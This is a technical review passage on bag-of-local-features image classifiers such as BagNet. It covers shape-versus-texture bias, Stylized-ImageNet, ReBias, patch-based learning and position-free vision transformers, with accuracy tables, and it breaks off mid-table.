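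In *Trivial or impossible*, Meding, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues (2021) tested BagNet-33 on ImageNet with ten other models chosen to be as different as possible, including a vision transformer, a recurrent network and a network trained to resist adversarial attacks. On 46.0% of the validation images, at least ten of the eleven models were right, and on another 11.5%, at least ten were wrong. Only the remaining 42.5% could show much about how the models differ.

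The researchers called the two groups "trivial" and "impossible". When they removed both, error consistency fell sharply, to near zero for many pairs of models. Removing images on which the models agree necessarily lowers their agreement somewhat, so the near-zero values exaggerate how different the models are. Still, the two groups are large enough to account for much of the similarity between any two ImageNet networks. People with no machine learning background could tell a trivial image from an impossible one 81% of the time, so much of the difficulty seems to come from the photographs themselves.

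This weakens the comparison by class and the comparison of logits. Almost any trained network will correctly classify a photograph of a single, clearly visible flamingo and give it a high flamingo score. If more than half of the images are this easy, or are too hard for any network, BagNet-33's results will resemble VGG-16's whether or not the two work in similar ways.

### Similar answers from different computations

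Even perfect error consistency would not show that ordinary networks decide the way BagNet does. The 2020 study by Geirhos and colleagues gives the example of two sorting programs, Quicksort and Mergesort, which always produce the same sorted list by different steps. Similar errors are therefore necessary but not sufficient for two systems to have the same strategy. High agreement is also common among networks with very different training. *On the surprising similarities between supervised and self-supervised models* (2020) reports that networks which learn their features without labels share as many errors with networks trained with labels as networks within either group share with each other.

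*Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?* (2020) compares 66 ImageNet models and finds that the larger the accuracy gap between two models, the less often the weaker one gets an image right that the stronger one gets wrong. The more accurate ResNet-50 therefore probably recognises most of the images that BagNet-33 recognises, even if it does so by other means.

Only the texturised images and the additivity test bear directly on how a network combines its evidence. In both, VGG-16 behaves much like a bag-of-features model. For ResNets and DenseNets, texture synthesis doesn't work, and the additivity test found stronger interactions. Brendel and Bethge acknowledge this difference in their discussion and say only that many networks follow a bag-of-features strategy "at least in part". This claim is easier to defend than their broader conclusion about fine-tuning,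 because the more accurate networks are the ones that behave least like bag-of-features models.

It is less clear what the deeper networks do differently. They might combine small features non-linearly, or their features might respond to larger structures. In ResNet-50, these two possibilities are nearly equivalent, because distant parts of an image can interact only within a single feature that covers both.

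Changing a few pixels can alter the decision about a whole photograph even in an additive network. If an attacker raises the "toaster" score of one BagNet patch far enough, the average for the whole image rises with it, and the network may predict "toaster" although no other patch has changed. Adversarial examples therefore don't by themselves show that ordinary networks process images globally.

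Local and global strategies are hard to tell apart on ordinary photographs. A real bicycle has spokes and tyre treads, and also two wheels joined by a frame. A network that detects the spokes and one that detects the layout will both classify it as a bicycle, and both will tend to fail when the bicycle is small, dark or half hidden. Their outputs differ only when an image contains the right parts in the wrong arrangement, or the right shape with the wrong texture.

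## When textures are unreliable: stylised images and training against local evidence (2019–2020)

Brendel and Bethge suggested that reliance on local features might explain why networks do badly on images unlike their training photographs. They argued that a network that has learned to recognise cats by fur and eyes will fail on a cartoon cat that has neither. If so, networks restricted to small patches should lose the most accuracy when textures change, and a network trained to rely less on local evidence should lose less.

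### Stylized-ImageNet

The 2018 study by Geirhos and colleagues first asked which cue wins when shape and texture disagree. They used style transfer, which repaints one image in the manner of another, to make the 1,280 conflict images that the 2021 study later reused, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. People and networks had to sort them into 16 everyday categories. The shape bias is the share of shape answers among the answers that match either cue:

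$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{n_{\text{shape}}}{n_{\text{shape}} + n_{\text{texture}}}$$

The ratio was 95.9% for people, 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. It leaves out answers that match neither cue, which were common because style transfer made a substantial share of the images hard for both people and networks. Burgert and colleagues later disputed that such results show a bias towards texture.

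Geirhos and colleagues suspected that networks ignore global shape because ImageNet doesn't require it, as BagNet's accuracy suggested. They therefore built Stylized-ImageNet, in which every ImageNet photograph keeps its label but takes on the style of a painting chosen at random from a collection of 79,434. The method, AdaIN, passes the photograph and the painting through a trained network. For each filter, it replaces the mean $\mu$ and spread $\sigma$ of the photograph's responses with those of the painting:

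$$\hat F_{ik} = \sigma_i^{\text{painting}}\;\frac{F_{ik}-\mu_i^{\text{photo}}}{\sigma_i^{\text{photo}}} + \mu_i^{\text{painting}}$$

As in the Gram matrix, $F_{ik}$ is the response of filter $i$ at position $k$. A second network then turns the new features back into an image. Suppose a filter responds to a photograph with 1, 1, 5, 5 at four positions, so the mean is 3 and the spread is 2. If its responses to the painting have a mean of 10 and a spread of 4, the new responses are 6, 6, 14, 14. The filter still responds more strongly at the last two positions, so the large contours survive while the surface changes.

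### BagNets on stylised images

Geirhos and colleagues trained ResNet-50 and the three BagNets on each dataset and tested them on both. The figures are top-5 accuracy, and random guessing would score 0.5%.

| Network | Photos → photos | Photos → stylised | Stylised → stylised | Stylised → photos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 92.9% | 16.4% | 79.0% | 82.6% |
| BagNet-33 | 86.4% | 4.2% | 48.9% | 53.0% |
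| BagNet-17 | 80.3% | 2.5% | 29.3% | 32.6% |
| BagNet-9 | 70.0% | 1.4% | 10.0% | 10.9% |

The second column supports the first half of the prediction. After training on photographs, ResNet-50 keeps less than a fifth of its accuracy on stylised images, BagNet-33 about a twentieth and BagNet-9 a fiftieth. But ResNet-50 also fails on most of these images, although its receptive field can cover a whole object. A wide receptive field evidently helps little here unless using it helps the network classify its training images.

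BagNet-33 is 6.5 points behind ResNet-50 on photographs but 30 points behind on stylised images (third column), even after training on them. BagNet-9's deficit grows from 23 points to 69. Stylising an image therefore removes much of the local evidence that makes small patches sufficient on ImageNet.

Stylisation doesn't remove all the local evidence. BagNet-33's accuracy of 48.9% is nearly a hundred times chance, probably because short stretches of contour, such as the curve of a beak, remain intact. As on photographs, this accuracy is only a lower bound on what 33-pixel patches allow. Geirhos and colleagues trained BagNet-33 with the settings they had chosen for ResNet-50, including an initial learning rate ten times the one Brendel and Bethge had used for BagNet, so better tuning might narrow the gap.

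The gap also does not show that ResNet-50 learned to use the arrangement of parts. Brush strokes make contours harder to follow, so a network may need a wider window just to tell the edge of a wing from a stroke of paint. Doshi and colleagues later found that stylised training barely raises a network's sensitivity to arrangement.

In the last column, ResNet-50 gets 82.6% when trained on stylised images and tested on photographs, compared with only 16.4% in the other direction. This is weaker evidence than it looks that features learned from stylised images are more general, because all the networks trained on stylised images started from weights already trained on photographs. Some of the 82.6% may be left over from that earlier training. How much is unclear, since BagNet-33 lost 33 points of its accuracy on photographs when it was trained on stylised images.

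### What stylised training improves

Training on stylised images raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 22% to 81%. Geirhos and colleagues also trained a network on stylised images and ordinary photographs together, then fine-tuned one version of it on photographs alone. The detection score below measures how well a system built on each network locates objects in PASCAL VOC 2007. Corruption error is measured on ImageNet-C, a set of ImageNet photographs with 15 kinds of added noise, blur, weather and digital damage. A lower error is better, and the scale sets AlexNet's at 100.

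| ResNet-50 trained on | Top-1 | Top-5 | Detection score | Corruption error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 76.1% | 92.9% | 70.7 | 76.7 |
| Stylised images | 60.2% | 82.6% | 70.6 | 77.3 |
| Both | 74.6% | 92.1% | 74.0 | 69.3 |
| Both, then photographs | 76.7% | 93.3% | 75.1 | 73.8 |

Combined training lowered the error on 13 of the 15 corruptions, none of which appeared in the training data. The performance of the network trained only on stylised images doesn't fit well with the view that shape bias explains this improvement. Its shape bias is close to a person's in many categories, but its overall corruption error is slightly higher than the ordinary network's. It copes better with noise and much worse with defocus blur, changes in brightness and JPEG compression. In a separate test with distortions such as noise and low contrast, it did better than the ordinary network on almost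 everything except blur.

### Penalising features that give the label away

Stylising the training images requires deciding in advance which cue to destroy. Two other methods instead train the main network to differ from a predictor limited to small patches.

The first is patch-wise adversarial regularisation, which Wang, Ge and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power*, built from an ordinary network and a small side classifier. The side classifier takes the features at one position of an early layer and tries to name the label of the whole image. It uses the same weights at every position, like BagNet's classifier. Write $\mathcal{L}_{\text{image}}$ for the main network's error, $\mathcal{L}_i$ for the side classifier's error at position $i$ and $N$ for the number of positions. Training then pursues two goals at once:

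$$\min_{\text{network}}\;\Big(\mathcal{L}_{\text{image}} - \frac{\lambda}{N}\sum_i \mathcal{L}_i\Big), \qquad \min_{\text{side classifier}}\;\frac{\lambda}{N}\sum_i \mathcal{L}_i$$

The side classifier is trained to reduce its errors while the early layer is trained to increase them, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. If an orange spot is enough for the side classifier to predict "goldfish", the penalty pushes the early layer towards features that predict the class only in combination with others. Wang and colleagues first train the network normally and then add the penalty.

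They tested one variant with a deeper side classifier, one with a three-by-three neighbourhood of positions, and one with a penalty on the second layer instead of the first. The CIFAR-10 tests below change the colour or texture of the test images. PACS contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of seven kinds of object. The network trains on three of these styles and is tested on the fourth.

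| Test images | Base network | Without penalty | With basic penalty | Best version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, greyscale | ResNet-50 | 87.7% | 88.1% | 88.1% |
| CIFAR-10, negative colours | ResNet-50 | 62.8% | 66.2% | 67.6% |
| CIFAR-10, random filter | ResNet-50 | 43.0% | 47.0% | 47.5% |
| CIFAR-10, radial filter | ResNet-50 | 62.4% | 63.8% | 63.8% |
| PACS, paintings | AlexNet | 63.3% | 66.9% | 66.9% |
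| PACS, cartoons | AlexNet | 63.1% | 67.1% | 68.3% |
| PACS, photographs | AlexNet | 87.7% | 88.6% | 89.6% |
| PACS, sketches | AlexNet | 54.0% | 62.6% | 64.1% |
| ImageNet-Sketch, top-1 | AlexNet | 12.0% | 13.1% | 13.1% |

The method also beat its competitors in most tests on handwritten digits with added background patterns. The gain on PACS sketches is the largest in the table, which fits the theory because sketches lack the colour that a model can use in a small patch.

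Wang and colleagues made ImageNet-Sketch for this work, and it has since become a common test. They searched Google Images for "sketch of" followed by each ImageNet class name, kept only black-and-white results and removed irrelevant ones by hand. If a class had fewer than 50 images left, they added flipped and rotated copies. The final set has 50,000 images, as many as the ImageNet validation set.

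On this larger test, the gain is only one point. The penalised network recognised 1,617 sketches that plain AlexNet missed, but missed 1,098 that AlexNet had recognised. Some of the new successes suggest that it used more of the object. It recognised a tricycle that AlexNet had classified as a safety pin, probably because of the frame under the seat, and an Afghan hound that AlexNet had classified as a mop. Some of the losses suggest the same, since the penalised network mistook keyboards with missing keys for crossword puzzles, which have a similar overall layout.

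The penalty is weaker than its purpose suggests, because the basic version applies a linear side classifier to AlexNet's first-layer features, whose windows are only 11 pixels wide. Later layers can combine a few neighbouring features into a 30-pixel detector for fur, which is still local. Penalising the second layer or a wider neighbourhood should counter this, but neither variant did consistently better than the basic one. Wang and colleagues also warn that the method can reduce accuracy on ordinary images when local patterns do predict the label.

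### ReBias: training a network to differ from a BagNet

*Learning De-biased Representations with Biased Representations* (Bahng, Chun and colleagues, 2019) used a complete BagNet as the negative example. Its method, ReBias, trains an 18-layer ResNet with a 435-pixel receptive field alongside BagNet18, a version of the same network with a receptive field limited to 43 pixels. ReBias pushes the ResNet's features to be statistically independent of the BagNet's.

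Measuring independence between two long lists of numbers is difficult, so Bahng and colleagues compare how the networks group images. Their measure is the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC). For a batch of $m$ images, let $K_{ij}$ be the similarity of images $i$ and $j$ according to the ResNet's features, from 1 for identical features down to 0 for very different ones, and let $L_{ij}$ be the same for the BagNet. After subtracting each row's mean, which gives $\tilde K$ and $\tilde L$, a simple estimate is

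$$\text{HSIC} \approx \frac{1}{(m-1)^2}\sum_{i,j}\tilde K_{ij}\,\tilde L_{ij}$$

Take four images: a frog in a swamp, a frog against the sky, a bird in a swamp and a bird against the sky. Suppose the BagNet's features are identical for images with the same background and very different otherwise, while the ResNet's features depend in the same way on the animal. Every entry of $\tilde K$ and $\tilde L$ is then 0.5 or −0.5. Half of the 16 products are 0.25 and half are −0.25, so the estimate is 0. If the ResNet also grouped the images by background, all 16 products would be 0.25 and the estimate would be 4/9, or about 0.44. With the similarity function that Bahng and colleagues use, the exact HSIC is zero only if the two sets of features are independent. (For training, they use a version of the estimate that corrects a small statistical bias.)

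With $f$ for the ResNet, $g$ for the BagNet and $\mathcal{L}$ now for classification error, the full objective is

$$\min_f\Big\{\mathcal{L}(f) + \lambda \max_g\big(\text{HSIC}(f,g) - \lambda_g\,\mathcal{L}(g)\big)\Big\}$$

The BagNet learns to classify well from small patches and to match the ResNet's groupings as closely as possible. The ResNet learns to classify well using groupings that the BagNet can't match. Training alternates between the two networks, and both weights, $\lambda$ and $\lambda_g$, are 1.

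Two networks can't be fully independent if both are accurate. In the nine-class ImageNet test below, the ReBias network gets 91.9% of images right and a BagNet18 trained alone gets 67.7%, so both must be right on at least 59.6% of images. Independent answers spread evenly over nine classes would agree on about 11%. ReBias therefore reduces the overlap with local evidence but can't eliminate it. Bahng and colleagues intend this, since small patches also contain useful signals.

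The clearest test uses handwritten digits on coloured backgrounds. Each digit nearly always has its own colour in training, but colours are random in the test. The negative example here has windows one pixel wide, so each feature can respond to colour but not to a digit's shape. Chakraborty and Das (2021), in *RC2020 Report*, repeated the experiment with the original code.

| Training digits with their own colour | Plain, original | ReBias, original | Plain, repeated | ReBias, repeated |
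|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 10.4% | 22.7% | 10.2% | 21.1% |
| 99.7% | 33.4% | 64.2% | 48.6% | 62.0% |
| 99.5% | 72.1% | 76.0% | 73.0% | 75.8% |
| 99.0% | 89.1% | 88.1% | 88.1% | 87.6% |

ReBias helps a lot when colour is almost perfectly reliable in training, though the largest gain shrank from 31 points to 13 when the experiment was repeated. The benefit disappears when 1% of the training digits have another colour. Chakraborty and Das also tried 2%, 5%, 10% and 15%, and plain training was slightly better each time. A few exceptions in the data seem to be enough for an ordinary network to learn the digits' shapes.

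For photographs, Bahng and colleagues grouped ImageNet classes into nine broader ones. One of their tests clusters the images by texture and weights each combination of texture and class equally, so unusual combinations count for more. Another uses ImageNet-A, a collection of web photographs that a ResNet-50 had misclassified.

| Method | Ordinary images | Texture-balanced | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-C accuracy |
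|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain ResNet18 | 90.8% | 88.8% | 24.9% | 54.2% |
| BagNet18 alone | 67.7% | 65.9% | 18.8% | 31.7% |
| Stylised training | 88.4% | 86.6% | 24.6% | 61.1% |
| ReBias | 91.9% | 90.5% | 29.6% | 57.5% |

ReBias improves on the plain network in every column, including ordinary images, where one might expect lower accuracy. Stylised training does better on corrupted images but has no advantage on ImageNet-A. The texture-balanced test is hard to interpret because BagNet18 loses only 1.8 points on it, and ResNet18 loses 2.0. If the test isolated reliance on texture, BagNet18 should lose far more.

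ReBias also works on video, where the network it trains against is limited in time instead of space. Training a video network to differ from one that processes single frames raised its accuracy from 18.9% to 22.4% on clips of mime artists, in which the scenery doesn't reveal the action.

Chakraborty and Das could not reproduce the ImageNet results. Their graphics card had room for only 16 images at a time instead of 128, and training broke down after the first epoch. HSIC compares pairs of images within a batch, and 128 images form 8,128 pairs while 16 form only 120. Adding up the results of eight small batches still leaves out every pair that spans two batches. The failure is therefore weak evidence about whether ReBias works at its intended batch size, but the attempt also provides no independent support for the ImageNet gains.

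### Is shape the reason for the gains?

Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021), in *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?*, separated two effects of stylised training. It makes texture uninformative, which favours shape, and it makes the training images much more varied. They trained 18-layer ResNets on photographs from 20 ImageNet classes, adding various sets of altered images. One set consisted of edge maps, black-and-white line drawings that a program extracts from photographs. Edge maps keep an object's shape and remove its texture without adding any variety of style.

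The table shows how often each network chose the shape or the texture in 100 images where the two conflict, and its average accuracy on corrupted images.

| Added to the photographs | Shape answers | Texture answers | Corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 11 | 39 | 64.7% |
| Stylised photographs | 34 | 2 | 77.6% |
| Edge maps | 46 | 15 | 62.0% |
| Stylised edge maps | 55 | 6 | 71.8% |
| Edge maps and stylised photographs | 62 | 5 | 71.6% |
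| Photographs blended with stylised edge maps | 22 | 13 | 79.0% |

Training with edge maps increased shape answers more than training with stylised photographs did, but it made the network slightly less robust than training with ordinary photographs alone. The most robust network had one of the lowest shape scores. All the networks scored about 87% on ordinary photographs, so differences in general accuracy can't explain the pattern. Mummadi and colleagues conclude that stylised images help mainly as varied training data, and that the higher shape bias is a by-product. Taking the styles from other ImageNet photographs worked nearly as well as taking them from paintings.

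They also found that a network trained only on photographs already has features that work on corrupted images. They kept its filters fixed and used blurred images to adjust only the scale and offset of its normalisation layers, which raised accuracy on blurred images from 43.0% to 77.3%. The same adjustment with stylised images raised the number of shape answers from 63 to 130 out of 400. Ordinary ImageNet training evidently produces some shape features but gives them little influence on the network's decisions.

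Other methods that raise shape bias also fail to make networks robust in general. Geirhos and colleagues (2021) compared 52 models and found that the more strongly a network had been trained against adversarial attacks, the higher its shape bias was, but the worse it performed on images with random damage. Larger training sets brought the biggest gains on altered images. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested 204 models and similarly found that robustness to artificial changes, including stylised images, seldom carried over to new, unaltered photographs from other sources. Only larger and more varied training data helped on several of those tests, though not always.

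*Quantifying and Inducing Shape Bias in CNNs via Max-Pool Dilation* (2026) looks for shape bias in the architecture instead. It spaces out the positions that a network's pooling windows cover, which widens the receptive field. But ResNet-50 failed on stylised images even though its receptive field was already wide enough, so widening it further may not produce shape bias.

### BagNets on other altered images

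Taori and colleagues also point out that a more accurate network usually does better on altered images without being any more robust. They therefore subtract the accuracy one would expect:

$$\rho = \text{accuracy on altered images} - \beta(\text{accuracy on ordinary images})$$

where $\beta$ is the trend across standard networks. This matters for BagNets, which start from a lower accuracy. Two networks are too few to fit such a trend to the nine-class results, but one can compare how much of its ordinary accuracy each keeps. On corrupted images, BagNet18 keeps 47% and ResNet18 keeps 60%. On ImageNet-A, both keep about 27%. Small patches therefore seem to be a handicap under noise and blur, where fine detail suffers most, but not on every kind of difficult image. ImageNet-A may flatter the BagNet, however, because its makers chose images that had defeated a ResNet.

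*On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) compares two ways of measuring how BagNets respond to shape and texture. On cue-conflict images, the three BagNets have shape preferences of between 1% and 7%, depending on the network and the scoring method, with no steady rise as the patches grow. On REFINED-BIAS, a benchmark that scores the two cues separately, sensitivity to shape rises from 0.05 for BagNet-9 to 0.10 for BagNet-17 and 0.24 for BagNet-33, while sensitivity to texture stays between 0.72 and 0.80. BagNets with larger patches are more sensitive to shape, but when the two cues conflict, texture is so much stronger that the difference hardly shows.

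## Later models that drop position or long-range features (2019–2022)

BagNet has no long-range features, ignores the order of patches and does not model interactions between them. Several later models are less restricted, which helps to show how much each property matters. Some use wider patches, one retains approximate position, and vision transformers without position information ignore order but can still combine distant patches.

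### Saccader and wider patches

In *Saccader*, Elsayed, Kornblith and Le (2019) trained a BagNet with 77-pixel patches. Each patch covers 12% of the image, or about a third of the area of a typical ImageNet object. The patches start 8 pixels apart, giving 361 (19 × 19) per image. On a random sample of 3,906 validation images, this network scored 72.0% top-1, compared with 76.7% for a ResNet-50 they also trained. Sampling error could shift either figure by about a point, but the 4.7-point gap is still about half of BagNet-33's.

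Saccader itself classifies an image from only a few of these patches. Elsayed and colleagues first trained the BagNet, then trained a second network to list the 361 positions in order of their highest class score. They then rewarded the combined system whenever the average of six patches gave the right class. With six patches, it scored 70.1% on the same sample, so most of the 361 patches add little to accuracy. Taking the patches with the highest class scores worked less well because they tended to cluster around one detail. A version with a stronger classifier and 331-pixel images reached 75.0% top-1 and 91.2% top-5 accuracy from six patches covering 29% of the image.

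However, the second network uses the whole image to choose patches, which is a form of interaction. If a bicycle frame leads it to pick a wheel instead of a piece of wall, the frame has changed how much the wheel counts. The plain BagNet's 72.0% is therefore the better measure of the accuracy possible from 77-pixel patches alone.

### Why patches might make learning easier

Madala, Chandrasekaran and Bunk (2022), in *CNNs Avoid Curse of Dimensionality by Learning on Patches*, offer a theory of why patches work so well. The "curse of dimensionality" is that the number of examples needed to cover a space grows exponentially with its dimensions. If $N$ examples lie evenly in a space with $D$ dimensions, the distance from a new point to the nearest example is roughly

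$$\mu \approx N^{-1/D}$$

as a share of the width of the space. A hundred examples leave gaps of 0.01 on a line, 0.1 in a square and 0.63 in ten dimensions. A 224-pixel colour image consists of 150,528 numbers, so by this measure even 1.28 million training images leave every new image about as far from its nearest neighbour as it could be.

Cutting images into patches helps in two ways. A patch has fewer dimensions, and each image yields many patches. The price is noise in the labels, because a patch of grass from a bicycle photograph now has the label "bicycle". Averaging over many patches should cancel much of that noise. Leaving out a factor that is close to 1 for most patch sizes, the theory puts the error at no more than about

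$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{T}}\left((NT)^{-3/D} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{K}\,\log\frac{1}{a}\right)$$

where $T$ is the effective number of patches per image, $D$ is now the number of values in a patch, $K$ is the number of classes and $a$ is the patch's share of the image area. The first term in the brackets is the distance to the nearest training patch, and the second is the label noise. Very small patches have very noisy labels, while whole images leave nothing to average, so the best size lies somewhere in between.

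The formula supports the theory's name less than one might expect. For 64-pixel patches on ImageNet, the distance term is 0.995, close to its maximum of 1, so nearly all of the predicted benefit comes from dividing by $\sqrt{T}$, which assumes that the patches' errors are uncorrelated. Madala and colleagues count one effective patch every 4 pixels, but 64-pixel patches 4 pixels apart share 94% of their pixels.

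The theory also assumes that the right answer for an image is the average of the right answers for its patches, so it can't serve as evidence that ordinary networks work this way. Madala and colleagues call their choice of functions preliminary and note that the formula ignores the network's size, can give absurd values, and shows no benefit from more training images, although large experiments have found one.

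Their experiment is useful whether or not the theory holds. They trained an ordinary ResNet-50 on one random patch per photograph at each step, using the photograph's label. For a test image, they averaged the logits of its patches. Top-1 accuracy was 66.5% with 64-pixel patches, 72.4% with 96-pixel patches and 74.7% with 128-pixel patches, compared with 78.4% for whole images. Training was slow, as the 96-pixel network reached 70.8% after 100 epochs but needed 1,280 to reach 72.4%.

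On smaller datasets, networks using patches do better than those using whole images, as the theory predicts. On STL-10, which has only 5,000 labelled training images, each 96 pixels wide, a network using 48-pixel patches scored 83.0%, compared with 70.3% for one using whole images. But the whole-image network had no data augmentation, and random cropping is a common form of augmentation, so the comparison is biased towards patches.

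The 64-pixel network does no better than the original BagNet-33, although its patches have almost four times the area. One likely reason is that BagNet's training measures the error only after averaging across patches, so the network can learn to allow for repeated evidence. If each patch's output were instead the exact probability of every class given that patch alone, averaging the logits would rank equally common classes as naive Bayes does, treating every patch as independent evidence. Ten patches of the same tyre would count as ten separate clues. Naive Bayes had also done much worse than a support vector machine on Csurka and colleagues' visual words. The architecture may matter too, since an ordinary ResNet-50 shrinks a 64-pixel patch to a two-by-two grid.

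Madala and colleagues also found that the patch-trained network and an ordinary ResNet-50 produce similar heatmaps, but they made the maps by feeding both networks one 32-pixel patch at a time. The maps therefore show what the ordinary network can recognise in a small patch, but not how it combines patches when it processes the whole photograph.

### Dictionaries of raw patches

BagNet's results don't show how much of its accuracy comes from the deep network that scores each patch. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Patches in Deep Convolutional Kernels Methods*, Thiry, Belilovsky and colleagues (2021) used almost no deep network. They cut 2,048 random patches from the training images and, after only a standard rescaling, used them as a dictionary of visual words. Their images were 64 pixels wide, so a 6-pixel patch covers as much of the scene as a 21-pixel patch of a standard 224-pixel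 image.

The method compares every patch of a new image with the dictionary and its negatives, and marks the closest entries with a 1 and the rest with a 0. It adds up these marks within overlapping regions and passes the totals to a linear classifier, the only part that learns from labels. The method reached 33.2% top-1 and 54.3% top-5 accuracy, which rose to 35.9% and 57.4% with images twice as wide.

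On CIFAR-10, replacing the real patches with random noise lowered accuracy by 8.1 points. Training the dictionary along with the classifier brought no gain, so a random sample of real patches evidently works as well for this method as a trained dictionary. The method beats the scattering transform with a linear classifier (44.7% top-5) but not the Fisher vectors of 2013 (74.3%), although Thiry and colleagues write that it can beat all earlier methods without learned representations.

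This model's classifier has separate weights for each region in a seven-by-seven grid that spans about 80% of the image's width. It can therefore learn rough positions, such as sky at the top, which a true bag of features cannot. In the linear version, each patch still adds to the class score independently of the others, so distant parts of the image do not interact.

Adding one hidden layer, which lets the classifier combine neighbouring regions non-linearly, raised top-1 accuracy by about six points to 39.4%, and top-5 accuracy to 62.1%. Some of the gain may come from more flexible use of the evidence within each region. Thiry and colleagues call the result competitive with BagNet-9, which scores 70.0% top-5. BagNet-17 is the fairer comparison given how much of the scene each patch covers, and its top-5 accuracy is 18 points higher than their model's. Thiry and colleagues note that ordinary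 networks lose 5 to 10 points on images this small, so low resolution probably explains part of the gap. The rest suggests that small patches contain a lot of evidence that only a deep network can extract.

### Averaged patches without labels

Chen, Bardes and colleagues (2022), in *Bag of Image Patch Embedding Behind the Success of Self-Supervised Learning*, tested whether patches are also enough when a network learns its features without the labels that BagNet uses. In the methods they studied, a network turns two random crops of one photograph into embeddings (lists of numbers), and training makes the two embeddings similar. A second term in the training objective keeps all embeddings from becoming identical. They replaced the usual variable-size crops with fixed-size patches and represented each image by the average of its patch embeddings.

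They also proved what one such training objective does. Write $p(x_1)$ and $p(x_2)$ for how often two patches occur, $p(x_1,x_2)$ for how often they occur in the same image, and $z_1$ and $z_2$ for their embeddings. Training then fits the embeddings so that, up to a constant factor,

$$z_1\cdot z_2 \approx \frac{p(x_1,x_2)}{p(x_1)\,p(x_2)}$$

Suppose spokes and saddles each make up 1% of all patches, and 0.2% of the pairs drawn from the same photograph consist of spokes and then a saddle. Random pairing would give 0.01%, so the ratio is 20 and their embeddings end up pointing in similar directions. Spokes and fur rarely share a photograph, so their ratio is close to 0. The network can therefore learn that spokes and saddles belong together without any information about their relative positions.

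Chen and colleagues measured accuracy with a linear probe, which is a linear classifier trained on the finished features. A ResNet-50 with 32-pixel patches reached 62% on ImageNet. In their main comparison, the patch-based version used averages of 16 patches and reached 67.9%, while VICReg, the standard method it was based on, reached 73.2%. They had not tuned the patch version and thought this might explain the difference.

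They then took a standard VICReg network and averaged its embeddings of many 100-pixel patches from the same image. The more patches they included, the closer the average came to the embedding of the whole image. This resembles BagNet's additivity, but training had built in some of the agreement between parts and whole by pulling together the embeddings of small and large crops of each photograph.

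### Transformers without position information

A vision transformer normally cuts a 224-pixel image into a 14-by-14 grid of patches, each 16 pixels wide. It adds a position embedding, a set of numbers that differs for each place on the grid, to the features of each patch. Without these numbers, the network has no direct information about where a patch came from.

Self-attention is what lets the patches interact. With $x_j$ for the features of patch $j$, and leaving out a scaling constant, the new features of patch $i$ are

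$$y_i = \sum_j a_{ij}\,Vx_j, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i\cdot k_j)}{\sum_m \exp(q_i\cdot k_m)}$$

The network computes $q_i$ from patch $i$ and $k_j$ from patch $j$, and $V$ is a learned matrix. Suppose an image has three patches: a wheel, a frame and some grass. The wheel's $q$ has a dot product of 0 with its own $k$, 2.1 with the frame's and 0 with the grass's. The weights are then about 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, so the wheel's new features consist mostly of information about the frame. If more grass replaces the frame, all three weights become one third. Later layers can therefore learn to give a wheel a high bicycle score only if there is a frame somewhere in the image.

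The formula doesn't depend on where the patches lie. As with the Gram matrix, moving the frame above the wheel only reorders the terms of a sum, so the final average over patches stays the same. Such a network lets distant patches interact but doesn't use their order.

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020), which introduced the vision transformer, calls the model without position embeddings a "bag of patches". Its accuracy was 61.4%, compared with 64.2% with position embeddings. Both figures come from a linear classifier fitted to five labelled images per class, so they are much lower than ordinary top-1 scores. In *An Empirical Study of Training Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (2021), a linear probe gave 74.9% without position embeddings and 76.5% with them. The paper suggests that the difference may be small either because a set of patches is enough to learn strong features or because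 the network did not make good use of the positions it had.

Networks that learn directly from labels show losses of a similar size. Removing all position information from *Transformer in Transformer* (2021), which also divides each patch into smaller ones, lowered accuracy by 1.0 point. A small vision transformer in *SeqPE* (2025) scored 78.8% without positions and between 80.4% and 81.2% with various ways of encoding them. On test images enlarged to 512 pixels, the version without positions scored 75.8%, slightly above the 75.4% of the version with standard learned embeddings. Chou, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *ViT Registers and Fractal ViT*, found a larger drop of 3.7 to 4.8 points, but they trained for only 90 epochs, which may be too few for a network to learn to make up for the missing positions.

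Leaving out position information from the start, as these networks do, does much less damage than disturbing it in a network that trained with it. In *How Vision Transformers Represent Position* (2026), swapping position information between patches of the same image changed the model's prediction from coffee pot to water jug, although the pixels stayed the same.

These losses may understate or overstate how much the arrangement of patches matters for ImageNet accuracy. They could understate it because patches contain clues about their neighbours. *Energy-Inspired Self-Supervised Pretraining for Vision Models* (2023) describes training a network to put shuffled patches back in place. To keep the network from simply matching pixels along the edges, the training blanked out the outermost one or two pixels of each patch and dropped half of the patches. A transformer without position embeddings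 could also match edge pixels to work out which patches adjoin, though trained networks may not do this.

Some of the one to five points may reflect where an object lies in the frame rather than how its parts are arranged, because position embeddings carry both kinds of information. Bruintjes and van Gemert (2025), in *Learning to Adapt to Position Bias in Vision Transformer Classifiers*, point out that photographers tend to centre their subject, so a network can gain accuracy by giving more weight to the middle. They trained transformers with and without position embeddings on several datasets. Removing the embeddings improved results on satellite images, where the content can lie anywhere, but made them much worse on house numbers, where the task is to read only the middle digit. Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, fell in between.

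### The cost of each restriction

Figures in the table are top-1 accuracy on ImageNet unless otherwise noted. Each row compares a restricted model with the closest unrestricted one available, except that the dictionary model is compared with a BagNet.

| Model | What it lacks | Restricted | Comparison | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet-33, original at full precision | All three properties beyond 33 pixels | 66.7% | 76.1% | 9.4 |
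| Madala and colleagues, 64-pixel patches | All three beyond 64 pixels | 66.5% | 78.4% | 11.9 |
| Elsayed and colleagues, BagNet with 77-pixel patches | All three beyond 77 pixels | 72.0% | 76.7% | 4.7 |
| Madala and colleagues, 96-pixel patches | All three beyond 96 pixels | 72.4% | 78.4% | 6.0 |
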